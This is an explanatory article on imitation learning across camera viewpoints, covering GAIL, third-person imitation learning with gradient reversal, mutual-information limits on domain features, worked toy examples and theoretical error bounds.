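# Learning domain-independent features for reward inference in imitation: adversarial domain confusion and mutual-information constraints

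## How a reward is inferred from watching an expert, and why a change of view breaks it

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker, learns a skill from recordings of an expert. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a reward, a number it receives after each step. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. This requires someone to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for an arm that should touch a dot but hard for one that should fold a shirt. A careless formula can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Recordings of an expert are often easier to obtain than a good formula.

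Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a strict form of the problem in which the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories (sequences of states and actions), cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which fits a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Its errors compound because one poor action takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Cloning also needs the expert's actions as commands that the learner's own motors can carry out, and a video of another arm doesn't contain these.

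Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a new policy on that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper is the usual reference, saw two uses for it, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026): modelling how people and animals learn, and building agents that do well in a particular setting. Inferring the reward is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains a less trivial case: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where s and s′ are successive states, γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state.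 Many of the algorithms were also slow, because each revision of the reward required another round of reinforcement learning.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), proposed by Ho and Ermon, avoids that inner loop. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to searching for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) records how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. GAIL therefore tries to match the expert's occupancy measure directly. It trains two networks against each other, an idea taken from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training a generator against a classifier.

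Each round begins with the learner running its current policy and recording the state-action pairs it passes through. Next comes the discriminator D, a classifier whose output is the probability that a pair came from the expert. It takes a gradient step or a few to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

The first term is largest when D is close to 1 on the expert's pairs, the second when D is close to 0 on the learner's. The best possible D has a simple form. A pair that the expert visits with frequency ρ_E and the learner with frequency ρ_π contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the total, and setting the derivative to zero gives

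$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The round ends with the policy. The discriminator stays fixed for the moment and supplies the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)),$$

which at the optimum equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, work out in their survey of the field. The reward is positive wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and negative wherever the learner goes too often. Ho and Ermon update the policy with trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step, and then the learner makes fresh recordings.

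In Reacher, a standard simulated task, a two-link arm moves in a plane and has to bring its fingertip to a coloured dot. Suppose that the expert's fingertip is on the dot in 60% of time steps and an untrained learner's in 2%, and ignore all other details. On the dot, D* is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97, and the reward is log 30, or about +3.4. Off the dot, D* is 0.40/1.38, or about 0.29, and the reward is about −0.9. The learner therefore gets more reward by moving to the dot and staying there. As it does so, the two frequencies converge. Once the learner matches the expert everywhere, the game is at equilibrium, and D outputs one half and the reward is zero for every pair. Fu and colleagues criticise GAIL on this point, because the final discriminator is then useless as a reward for training another agent from scratch.

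Published versions use different conventions. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, and their policy minimises log D. When the discriminator is fully trained, this lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a symmetric measure of how far two distributions differ. The reward given above instead lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence from learner to expert, because its average over the learner's own pairs is the negative of that divergence. This is why some accounts describe GAIL in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both divergences are zero only when the occupancy measures agree, so the choice makes little difference to what follows.

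Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations, but it needed a lot of practice in the simulator. In all these tests, the expert and the learner had the same body, and the discriminator received the same variables for both.

### The same arm from two cameras

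Suppose one camera films the expert's arm and another, about 40 degrees further round, films the learner's. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) set up Reacher this way in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, and also changed the length of the arm and the colour of the dot. The running example here changes only the camera angle. The recordings are now images without actions, so the discriminator judges an observation o, which may be one frame or several in a row.

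The source domain is the environment, camera view and body in the expert's recordings, and the target domain is the environment, camera view and body in which the learner acts. The domain label d is 1 for observations from the source domain and 0 for those from the target domain. The expert label c is 1 for observations of expert behaviour and 0 for all others. A useful reward has to follow task progress, which is how far the scene in an observation has come towards the goal. For the arm, progress depends mostly on the distance left between fingertip and dot.

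GAIL trains its discriminator to predict c. But every expert frame comes from the first camera and every learner frame from the second, so c always equals the camera label d in these data, and a network that recognises the camera can classify every frame correctly. In the experiment of Stadie and colleagues, the new angle changed the image background from largely grey to roughly 30% black, so the discriminator could identify the camera by counting dark pixels, without locating the arm. They warned that it would quickly learn to rely on such differences.

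Consider what the learner then earns. Say that D is 0.999 on anything from the first camera and 0.001 on anything from the second. With the fingertip on the dot, the reward is log(0.001/0.999), about −6.9. With the fingertip at the far side of the plane it is also −6.9. Over an episode of 50 steps every policy collects about −345, whether it solves the task or flails at random. A policy update works by making the better-paid actions more likely, and here no action is better paid than another. (Where an episode can end early, a constant penalty is worse than uninformative, since it pays the learner to end the episode by any means it can find.)

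The formula for the optimal discriminator gives the same result. The expert's recordings contain no frames from the second camera, so ρ_E is zero on everything the learner can produce, and D* is zero there too. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore at its maximum, as it is for any two distributions that don't overlap. The learner can't reduce the divergence by moving the arm better, because it controls the joints but not the camera.

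Real discriminators are imperfect, so their output may retain some trace of task progress. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) reports scores for a baseline image-based imitator of the GAIL type, with nothing to stop the discriminator from using domain information. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 1, this baseline scored 0.988 on Reacher, an arm task, when the two domains were identical. Its score fell to 0.290 when only the body differed, 0.200 when only the appearance differed, and 0.186 when both did. On a second task, balancing an inverted pendulum, changing the appearance lowered the score less, from 1.018 to 0.677. The size of the drop therefore depends on the task, though on Reacher the collapse is close to complete.

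Larger models and data sets have not solved this problem. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Pixels* that reward models trained on large collections of robot data still misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same thing. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) write in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* that policies that map pixels directly to actions degrade sharply when the camera moves.

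### Four kinds of recording, one of them missing

The two labels divide all possible recordings into four kinds.

| | Expert behaviour (c = 1) | Other behaviour (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Source domain (d = 1)** | Source expert: the demonstrations | Source non-expert: for example, the expert's arm moving at random |
| **Target domain (d = 0)** | Target expert: missing | Target non-expert: the learner's arm moving at random, and its own attempts at the task |

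The problem arises because there are no expert recordings from the target domain (the empty cell). If someone could record expert behaviour with the learner's arm and camera, ordinary GAIL would suffice without the source domain. Some methods partly make up for the missing recordings with proxy tasks, which are related tasks that have expert recordings in both domains. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, object that in many realistic cases no expert recordings from the target domain exist for any task, and they use the other three kinds of recording.

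Random motion, by contrast, takes almost no effort to record. Recordings from both domains in which nobody is attempting the task are called prior data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) assume the same three kinds of recording as Choi and colleagues. They collect 50 episodes per task in each domain, drawing actions uniformly at random for the non-expert part.

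Source non-expert recordings alone do not cure the fault. They do stop c and d from being identical, because the first camera now shows both good and bad behaviour. A discriminator that uses only the camera therefore misclassifies half of the first camera's frames (if the two sets are equal in size), and it has to find the fingertip to tell good behaviour from bad. But it can still learn the rule "expert if the view is from the first camera and the fingertip is near the dot". This rule fits all three available kinds of recording without error, yet it gives every frame from the second camera the same low score. Only target expert recordings would contradict it, so a method that lacks them has to keep information about the camera from reaching the discriminator.

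### Measuring what the features reveal

The first step in keeping the discriminator from using information about the camera is to split it into two parts. An encoder turns the image into a feature vector z, a short list of numbers. The reward discriminator proper receives only z, so whatever the encoder leaves out cannot affect the reward. The remaining difficulty is measuring how much z reveals about the domain, and information theory provides the units for this.

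The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. With natural logarithms, which most training code uses, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

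$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z),$$

or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It comes out the same with X and Z exchanged. For the arm, with half of all frames from each camera, H(d) is 1 bit, and two possible encoders compare as follows:

- z records the background colour, which settles the camera every time: I(z; d) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- z is a single on/off feature that agrees with the camera in 90% of frames from either side: I(z; d) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

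The mutual information between z and the domain is zero only when z has the same distribution in both domains, so that even an ideal classifier could only guess which domain z came from. The second encoder's feature is far from meeting this condition, even though it carries only about half a bit of information about the domain.

The methods that follow all aim to learn features that keep information about task progress and discard information about the domain. For the arm, z might hold the distance from fingertip to dot, which is the same from either camera, and nothing about the background. Stadie and colleagues wrote this aim as a constrained problem, in which the encoder and the reward discriminator learn to predict c subject to I(z; d) = 0. They approximated the constraint by gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to prevent a second classifier from predicting the domain. Cetin and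 Celiktutan instead estimate the mutual information and set explicit limits on it. In both methods, the domain label is known for every recording, because one always knows which camera took it, but task progress has no label and stays in z only to the extent that it helps the reward discriminator distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour.

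## Third-person imitation learning: gradient reversal applied to the reward

Stadie and colleagues named their method third-person imitation learning (TPIL), after the position of a learner that watches somebody else perform the task. Burnwal and colleagues class it with the methods that learn features independent of the viewpoint. The main alternative is to translate the expert's recordings into the learner's view and then imitate as usual. Written out, the TPIL problem is

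$$\min_{F,\,D}\ \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(D(F(o_i)),\,c_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(F(o);d)=0,$$

where F is the encoder, D the reward discriminator and o_i the i-th observation. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a guess of one half. The policy works against this minimisation, as in GAIL, by producing behaviour that raises the discriminator's loss.

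The constraint is hard to impose directly. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) explain in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* that the features of two domains are hard to compare because they have many dimensions and their distributions keep changing during training. Stadie and colleagues adopt Ganin and Lempitsky's solution, which is to train a domain classifier Q to predict the domain label from z and use its loss to measure how much the features still differ between domains.

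Information theory supports this substitution, up to a point. The lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier of z can reach is the conditional entropy H(d|z). Any actual classifier does as well as that or worse, so its average loss L_D gives a lower bound:

$$I(z;d)\ \ge\ H(d)-L_D.$$

With half the frames from each camera, H(d) is 0.693 nats. If a domain classifier has a loss of 0.2, z therefore contains at least 0.49 nats of information about the camera. At a loss of 0.693, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any features. A classifier that is too small or undertrained can therefore perform at chance even when the features still reveal the camera.

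### One encoder, two classifiers

The networks in TPIL are small. The encoder passes 50-by-50-pixel colour images through two convolutional layers of five filters each. The reward discriminator and the domain classifier both take the encoder's output as input, and each has two layers of 128 units before its final prediction.

The reward discriminator receives the features of two frames, z_t and z_{t+4}. Stadie and colleagues added the later frame because a static image is often ambiguous. If a point mass is still far from its target, the policy may be bad or the starting position may have been unlucky, and only movement can show which. The domain classifier receives z_t alone. Because both frames pass through the same encoder, training against the domain classifier affects the features of both. But the classifier cannot detect domain clues that appear only when two frames are compared, such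 as how fast a longer arm sweeps across the image.

The two classifiers make opposite demands on the encoder, which should help the first and hinder the second. Gradient reversal lets a single pass of ordinary training do both. Between the encoder and the domain classifier sits a function G that passes values through unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The full objective for one pair of frames is

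$$\min_{F,\,D,\,Q}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(D(z_t,z_{t+4}),\,c\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(Q(G(z_t)),\,d\big).$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the second term acts on the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky call G a "pseudo-function" because its derivative is inconsistent with its values, which is impossible for an ordinary function.

The paper by Stadie and colleagues defines D in two opposite ways. Its equations follow Ho and Ermon, with D as the probability that behaviour came from the learner and −log D as the reward. Its algorithm instead pays the learner the probability that the frames came from the expert. The account here keeps to the algorithm: D is the probability of expert behaviour and the reward is D itself, a number between 0 and 1. (Two intermediate equations also have the domain classifier maximise its own loss, which would merely train it to answer wrongly. The final objective corrects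 this.)

Training starts with a set of source-domain recordings that includes both successes and failures. In each round, the algorithm samples from this set, adds new episodes from the learner, shuffles them and updates all three networks on the objective above. The learner then records more episodes, the discriminator assigns a reward to each pair of frames, and trust region policy optimisation updates the policy.

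### One update by hand

A toy version of the arm with two cameras shows which way each loss pushes the encoder. Two numbers describe a frame: p is +1 if the fingertip is near the dot and −1 if it is far away, and g is +1 for the first camera's grey background and −1 for the second camera's darker one. The encoder produces a single feature, z = up + vg. It starts with u = v = 0.5, so z mixes task progress and camera in equal parts. Each classifier multiplies z by a weight that starts at 1 and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The toy leaves out the second frame. Its batch holds four frames, two of them identical:

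| Frame | p | g | z | σ(z) | c | d | σ(z) − c | σ(z) − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source expert, near the dot | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Source non-expert, far from it | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Learner, far from it (two frames) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The last two columns are the derivatives of the two losses with respect to z, because for a logistic classifier that derivative is the prediction minus the label. Multiplying them by p gives the derivative for u, and multiplying by g gives the derivative for v. Averaged over the four frames, they come to:

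| | For u (progress) | For v (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward loss | −0.327 | −0.077 |
| Domain loss | −0.077 | −0.327 |
| Reward loss minus domain loss (λ = 1) | −0.250 | +0.250 |

Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative. The reward loss alone would raise both weights, since the camera also helps predict c when every expert frame comes from the first camera. The domain loss alone would also raise both, mainly v. Reversal subtracts the second row from the first. At a learning rate of 0.1, u then rises from 0.5 to 0.525 and v falls from 0.5 to 0.475, so the feature depends more on progress and less on the camera. The domain classifier comes after G, so its own gradient is not reversed. Its weight rises from 1 to 1.02, which makes it slightly better at detecting the remaining camera information.

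With the same numbers, λ must be between roughly 0.2 and a little over 4 for the camera weight v to fall while the progress weight u rises. If λ is smaller, the encoder keeps learning the camera. If λ is larger, the encoder unlearns progress too, because only the first camera in this batch shows the fingertip near the dot, so progress also helps identify the domain.

### Where the idea came from

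Gradient reversal comes from domain adaptation, a branch of computer vision that trains classifiers on labeled images of one kind and applies them to unlabeled images of another. The phrase "domain confusion" goes back to *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014), in which Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues added to the usual loss a penalty on the distance between the two domains' average feature vectors, without using a domain classifier. This method is milder than gradient reversal, but they warned that too heavy a penalty gives a degenerate representation in which all points lie too close together.

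Ganin and Lempitsky described mean-matching as a first-order approximation to their own approach, since two sets of features can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. On a benchmark for transfer from Amazon product photos to webcam images, their domain classifier raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.3% with the same network architecture, though they also used more of the unlabelled images. When they trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended into photographs, gradient reversal raised accuracy from 57% to 81%, while a network trained on labelled blended images reached 99%. The method failed to transfer from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

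The toy example's derivatives show that gradient reversal pushes the encoder in proportion to the domain classifier's error, σ(z) − d. When the domains look very different and the classifier is 99.9% sure of the correct one, the error is 0.001 and the encoder receives almost no signal. When the classifier is badly wrong, the encoder receives a full-strength push to make it more wrong. The encoder could completely defeat the current classifier by flipping the sign of its camera feature, but this would remove no information and would work only until the classifier retrained.

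*Adapting Deep Visuomotor Representations with Weak Pairwise Constraints* (Tzeng, Devin and colleagues, 2015) avoids that second problem with a different loss. It trains the encoder to bring the domain classifier's output to one half for each of two domains, so a confidently wrong answer is also penalized. The paper applied this loss to simulated and real images of a PR2 robot, together with a second loss that pulled matching pairs of images together. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried replacing gradient reversal by swapping the domain labels in the encoder's loss, which gives stronger gradients early in training when the domains are far apart, but they saw no significant improvement.

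Ganin and Lempitsky guarded against a noisy, half-trained domain classifier by raising λ gradually from 0 to 1. It reaches about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Their reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. TPIL instead uses the form in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), their longer paper with six co-authors, where the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the loss. This means λ also scales the domain classifier's own gradient, which should matter little in TPIL because its optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

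More importantly, Ganin and Lempitsky train their label predictor only on source images, because the target images have no labels, whereas TPIL also trains its reward discriminator on the learner's frames. It labels all of these frames "non-expert", including those in which the learner succeeds. The reward loss therefore keeps pushing the encoder to distinguish the learner's camera, and the domain loss has to outweigh that push.

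### Why the expert's domain must also contain failures

TPIL needs recordings of unsuccessful behaviour in the source domain. Without the source non-expert frame, the expert and domain labels in the toy batch agree on every frame, so the two losses have the same gradient. The encoder's update is then (1 − λ) times that gradient, and no value of λ separates information about progress from information about the camera. The encoder learns to represent the camera when λ is below 1, loses information about both progress and the camera when λ is above 1, and doesn't change when λ is exactly 1.

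Okumura, Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Domain-Adversarial and -Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning*, use the same combination of recordings and point out that it also helps the domain classifier. Expert and novice recordings share a domain label but differ in quality, so the classifier can't predict the domain from quality alone.

The failures also affect the late stages of training. Suppose that z records only whether the fingertip is on the dot, and that each batch has equal numbers of expert, failed and learner frames. As before, the expert is on the dot in 60% of frames and random motion in 2%. The best possible D is the expert's share of all frames with a given z. At the start this is 0.60/0.64, or 0.94, on the dot and 0.40/2.36, or 0.17, off it. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.60/1.22, or 0.49, on the dot and 0.40/1.78, or 0.22, off it. GAIL's reward would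 be flat by then, but this one is still higher on the dot because the failed frames, which are mostly off the dot, stay in every batch.

Demonstration videos normally show only successes, so to meet this requirement somebody has to go back to the expert's environment and film poor behaviour. TPIL does not need such a set from the target domain, because the learner's own attempts serve the same purpose there. Cetin and Celiktutan, by contrast, collect prior data in both domains.

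### Three simulated tasks

Stadie and colleagues tested TPIL on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the point task, a point mass has to reach a target in a plane, and the two domains differ in the target's colour and by about 40 degrees in camera angle. In the reacher task, the domains differ as described earlier. In the inverted pendulum task, which requires balancing a pole, only the pole's colour differs.

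They also changed the usual pendulum rules so that every episode has the same length, whether or not the pole falls. This is a sensible precaution when the reward is between 0 and 1. If a fall ended the episode, a learner could collect more reward by staying upright longer, even from a discriminator that had learned nothing about balancing.

TPIL found reasonable policies on all three tasks, with results averaged over five trials each. Training was quite unstable early on, which Stadie and colleagues attribute to domain confusion "wreaking havoc on the learned cost". After several iterations the policies settled and the spread of rewards shrank substantially. The behaviour of gradient reversal described above probably accounts for some of the instability. While the domain classifier is still poor, it sends the encoder large gradients that have little to do with the camera, and each encoder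 update changes the reward the policy is trained on. Stadie and colleagues keep λ fixed and don't mention a gradual increase like Ganin and Lempitsky's.

The most informative comparison tests the complete TPIL method against versions without the domain loss, without the later frame, and without either, the last of which is very close to GAIL. The domain loss was essential for strong performance on all three tasks, while the later frame helped only marginally. No single gap between the frames was best on every task, though a gap of four frames worked well on each. If the gap is too short, little changes between the two images, and if it is too long, the link between action and result becomes hard to recover. With too long a gap, the learner did worse than with single images.

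They also compared TPIL with three other ways to obtain a policy:

- Reinforcement learning on the true reward and the full state served to calibrate the scale.
- GAIL with demonstrations from the learner's own viewpoint, their upper bound for imitation, did better than TPIL, though they judged TPIL competitive with it.
- A policy trained on first-person data and then moved unchanged to the other environment failed badly.

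The last of these is a weak baseline because it includes no domain adaptation. The evidence that gradient reversal itself improves performance comes from the comparison with the version without the domain loss.

Two further experiments varied the camera angle. On the point task, the final reward after 20 rounds of training changed roughly linearly with the angle between the views. On Reacher the relation was more erratic. Neither experiment used the pendulum, because only its colour differed, and the paper calls a gradual colour change "the definition of uninteresting science".

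Stadie and colleagues concluded that the learned features were domain-agnostic, and they plotted the domain classifier's accuracy over training. By the bound given earlier, low accuracy for this classifier doesn't establish that the features are free of domain information. A stricter test would freeze the encoder and train a new, larger classifier on its output until it stopped improving. For imitation, the learner's success is better evidence, because it shows that any camera information left in the features did not dominate the reward.

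### Too little pressure, too much, and a view that cannot be aligned

Stadie and colleagues report that when λ was too low, learning was slower and the features were not domain-invariant. When λ was too high, the objective destroyed information so fast that the method could not recover an accurate reward. Similarly, a large λ in the toy update lowers the weight on progress along with the weight on the camera.

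λ is hard to choose in practice because "Third-Person Imitation Learning" compares its values by the policy's final true reward, which people who need imitation learning generally don't have. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest a check that needs no target labels. Adaptation tends to succeed when the label predictor has low test error on the source domain and the domain classifier has high error. The same check could be run on a reward discriminator, using source recordings held back from training. It would detect the loss of task information from the source images, but it couldn't confirm that the features rank the learner's own frames correctly.

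In the second failure, Stadie and colleagues changed the pendulum's camera angle as well, and the domain-invariant features held too little information for imitation to succeed. They attribute this to the pendulum's lack of a target point. In the point and Reacher tasks, success means that two things in the image coincide, which they do from either camera. A balanced pole has to be vertical, and how vertical looks in the image depends on the camera, so an encoder that has to hide the camera angle can keep much less information about whether the pole is balanced. The failure therefore needn't come from a badly chosen λ, since removing all domain information can also remove information the task needs.

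Jiang et al. (2020), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning via Image Difference and Variational Discriminator Bottleneck (Student Abstract)*, kept the TPIL framework but used differences between images and added a bottleneck that limits how much information of any kind reaches the discriminator. They report better performance than TPIL on Reacher and the inverted pendulum.

### Adding a state space model

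Okumura and colleagues objected that TPIL needs a great deal of practice because it learns its policy by trial and error alone. They added a state space model, a network that summarises past images and actions in a compact state, predicts how that state will change, and reconstructs the image from it. The learner plans by trying out candidate action sequences in this model and choosing those with the best predicted reward.

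The addition also changes what keeps task information in the features. In TPIL, only the reward loss does this. Okumura and colleagues block the reward discriminator's gradient from reaching the state, and rely on reconstruction and prediction to preserve the positions and movements of objects. An adversarial domain loss, which has the same effect on the features as gradient reversal, penalises domain information in them. They also give the domain label to the decoder, which redraws the image, so that it can fill in the right colours without the state having to store them.

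Their setting is easier than TPIL's in some respects, because the expert recordings include actions and the main version combines the imitation reward with a true task reward. In the first of two simulated tasks, a robot finger spins an object that the camera films from a tilted angle. In the second, a robot inserts a connector that human fingers hold in the expert's images. The mean scores after 1,000 episodes were as follows.

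| Version | Finger-Spin, tilted view | Connector-Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss and domain labels | 406 | 40.2 |
| Domain labels only | 394 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial loss only | 123 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the domain labels. The adversarial loss added almost nothing to them and failed when used alone. Okumura and colleagues attribute this to its weight, λ, which they had set to 1. With λ = 3, the complete method beat the version without the adversarial loss on Connector-Insertion. The best value differed from task to task, and they suggest varying λ actively during training.

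## When removing all domain information removes the task

TPIL replaces its constraint, I(z; d) = 0, with a domain classifier whose loss gives only a lower bound on I(z; d). To find the size of the gap, let Q(d|z) be the probability that the domain classifier gives to domain d after seeing features z. Its average log-likelihood, which is minus its cross-entropy loss, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(d|z)] = -H(d|z)-\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(d|z)\,\|\,Q(d|z)\big)\big].$$

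Here p(d|z) is the true share of each domain among frames with features z, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term. The best possible classifier, with Q equal to p, closes it, which gives

$$I(z;d)=H(d)+\max_Q\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(d|z)].$$

The mix of recordings in the batch fixes H(d), so an encoder that raises the domain classifier's loss lowers an estimate of I(z; d). Gradient reversal and explicit limits on mutual information therefore act on the same quantity. However, an encoder that defeats the current classifier may still reveal the camera. For example, flipping the sign of a feature can defeat the classifier, but it only raises the KL term in the first equation and leaves H(d|z) unchanged.

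When half the frames come from each domain, the best classifier gives the source domain a probability of p_S(z)/(p_S(z) + p_T(z)), where p_S and p_T are the distributions of the features in the source and target domains. Substituting this gives

$$I(z;d)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_S+p_T),$$

which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. In bits, its maximum is 1. GAIL's policy lowers the same kind of divergence between the expert's behaviour and its own. If the only recordings are of the expert in the source domain and the learner in the target domain, the policy and the encoder can both reduce the divergence between the features. The policy does so by behaving more like the expert, and the encoder by recording less about each frame.

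### Twelve frames

A toy example by Cetin and Celiktutan shows what the encoder may have to discard. The task is to reach a goal state and stay there. Each frame consists of two binary variables: x, which equals the domain label, and y, which is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Two episodes from the expert and two from the learner, each three frames long, give these counts:

| | Goal state (y = 1) | Elsewhere (y = 0) |
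|---|---|---|
| Expert, source domain | 4 | 2 |
| Learner, target domain | 1 | 5 |

An ideal encoder would drop x and keep y. But y also says something about the domain, because four of the five goal frames come from the source domain and only two of the seven others do. The uncertainty that remains about the domain is

$$H(d|y)=\tfrac{5}{12}(0.722)+\tfrac{7}{12}(0.863)=0.804\ \text{bits},$$

where 0.722 and 0.863 are the entropies of a 4-to-1 and a 2-to-5 split. Since H(d) is 1 bit, the goal feature carries 0.196 bits about the domain. It contains nothing about how either camera's images look. The expert simply reaches the goal more often, so a goal frame is evidence for the expert's camera.

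A limit of zero therefore rules out the feature that the reward needs. Cetin and Celiktutan conclude that a deterministic encoder under this limit cannot keep any useful information. The counts show why. The expert's frames split 4 to 2 and the learner's 1 to 5, so each feature value can have the same share in both domains only if every frame gets the same value.

In these data the expert label c equals the domain label d on every frame, so a feature that encoded c perfectly would carry a full bit of information about the domain. The recorded failures in TPIL make the two labels less dependent. If expert frames, source-domain failures and learner frames each make up a third of the batch, c and d each have an entropy of 0.918 bits. The pair (c, d) has three equally likely values, so its entropy is 1.585 bits. The mutual information between c and d is therefore 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about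 0.25 bits.

Including failures in the source recordings also helps with the goal feature. If the failures reach the goal as rarely as the learner does, in 1 frame out of 6, the source recordings as a whole show it in 5 frames out of 12, and the feature carries 0.048 bits about the domain instead of 0.196. The conflict is much smaller, but a limit of exactly zero would still rule out the feature.

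### A lower bound on the error

In the toy example, the goal state is more common in one domain than in the other. Such a difference in how often each outcome occurs is label shift. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it limits any classifier built on domain-invariant features. Let Y be a yes-or-no label that the input determines, and let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates of one shared classifier in the source and target domains. Write d_JS for the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance. Then

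$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do.

The proof bounds the distance between the true label distributions in the two domains by the sum of three distances: from the source labels to the source predictions, from the source predictions to the target predictions, and from the target predictions to the target labels. The classifier's only input is z, so its predictions can't differ between the domains by more than z does, and the second distance is small when the features are invariant. The other two must then account for the rest of the distance between the label distributions, and each is at most the square root of the error rate in its domain.

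With the goal state as the label, the divergence between the label distributions is again 0.196 bits, because the identity for features also holds for labels. If the features carry no domain information, the two error rates must add up to at least half of that, or 0.098. This bound uses base 2 logarithms, which give the divergence the maximum of 1 that Zhao and colleagues assume. With natural logarithms, the same formula gives a valid but weaker bound of 0.068. If the features may keep 0.05 bits about the domain, the base 2 bound falls to 0.024, and at 0.196 bits it falls to zero.

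For this example the bound is very loose. Invariant features make the classifier predict "goal" in the same share q of frames in both domains. The true shares are 2/3 in the source and 1/6 in the target, so the source error is at least |2/3 − q| and the target error at least |q − 1/6|. These add up to at least 0.5 for any q. The deterministic encoder of the toy example does even worse because it gives every frame the same features. The classifier's best option is then to always predict "elsewhere", with errors of 2/3 in the source and 1/6 in the target.

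Real images contain more detail than two binary variables, which gives an encoder another way to remove domain information. It can divide the learner's off-goal frames by something irrelevant, such as the angle of the elbow, and give some of them the same features as goal frames, until those features are equally common in both domains. With TPIL's failures in the batch, 5/12 of the source frames and 1/6 of the learner's frames show the goal. If the encoder represents the source frames correctly, it has to misrepresent a quarter of the learner's frames as showing the goal. The learner would then receive reward for holding its elbow at a certain angle.

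The lower bound can also be uninformative. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 in the upper half of the source interval and in the lower half of the target interval, and 0 elsewhere. A single rule, "1 if the input is between −1/2 and 3/2", is correct on both domains. Suppose an encoder shifts both intervals onto the range from 0 to 1. The feature distributions and label frequencies then match exactly across domains, so the lower bound is zero. But the source and target labels are now opposite at every point, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1.

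In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) proved that the target error is at least the disagreement between the two domains' correct labellings of the features, minus both the source error and the remaining distance between the feature distributions. In the example above, the disagreement is 1 and the distance is 0, so a classifier with no source error must be wrong on every target input. However, computing the disagreement requires target labels.

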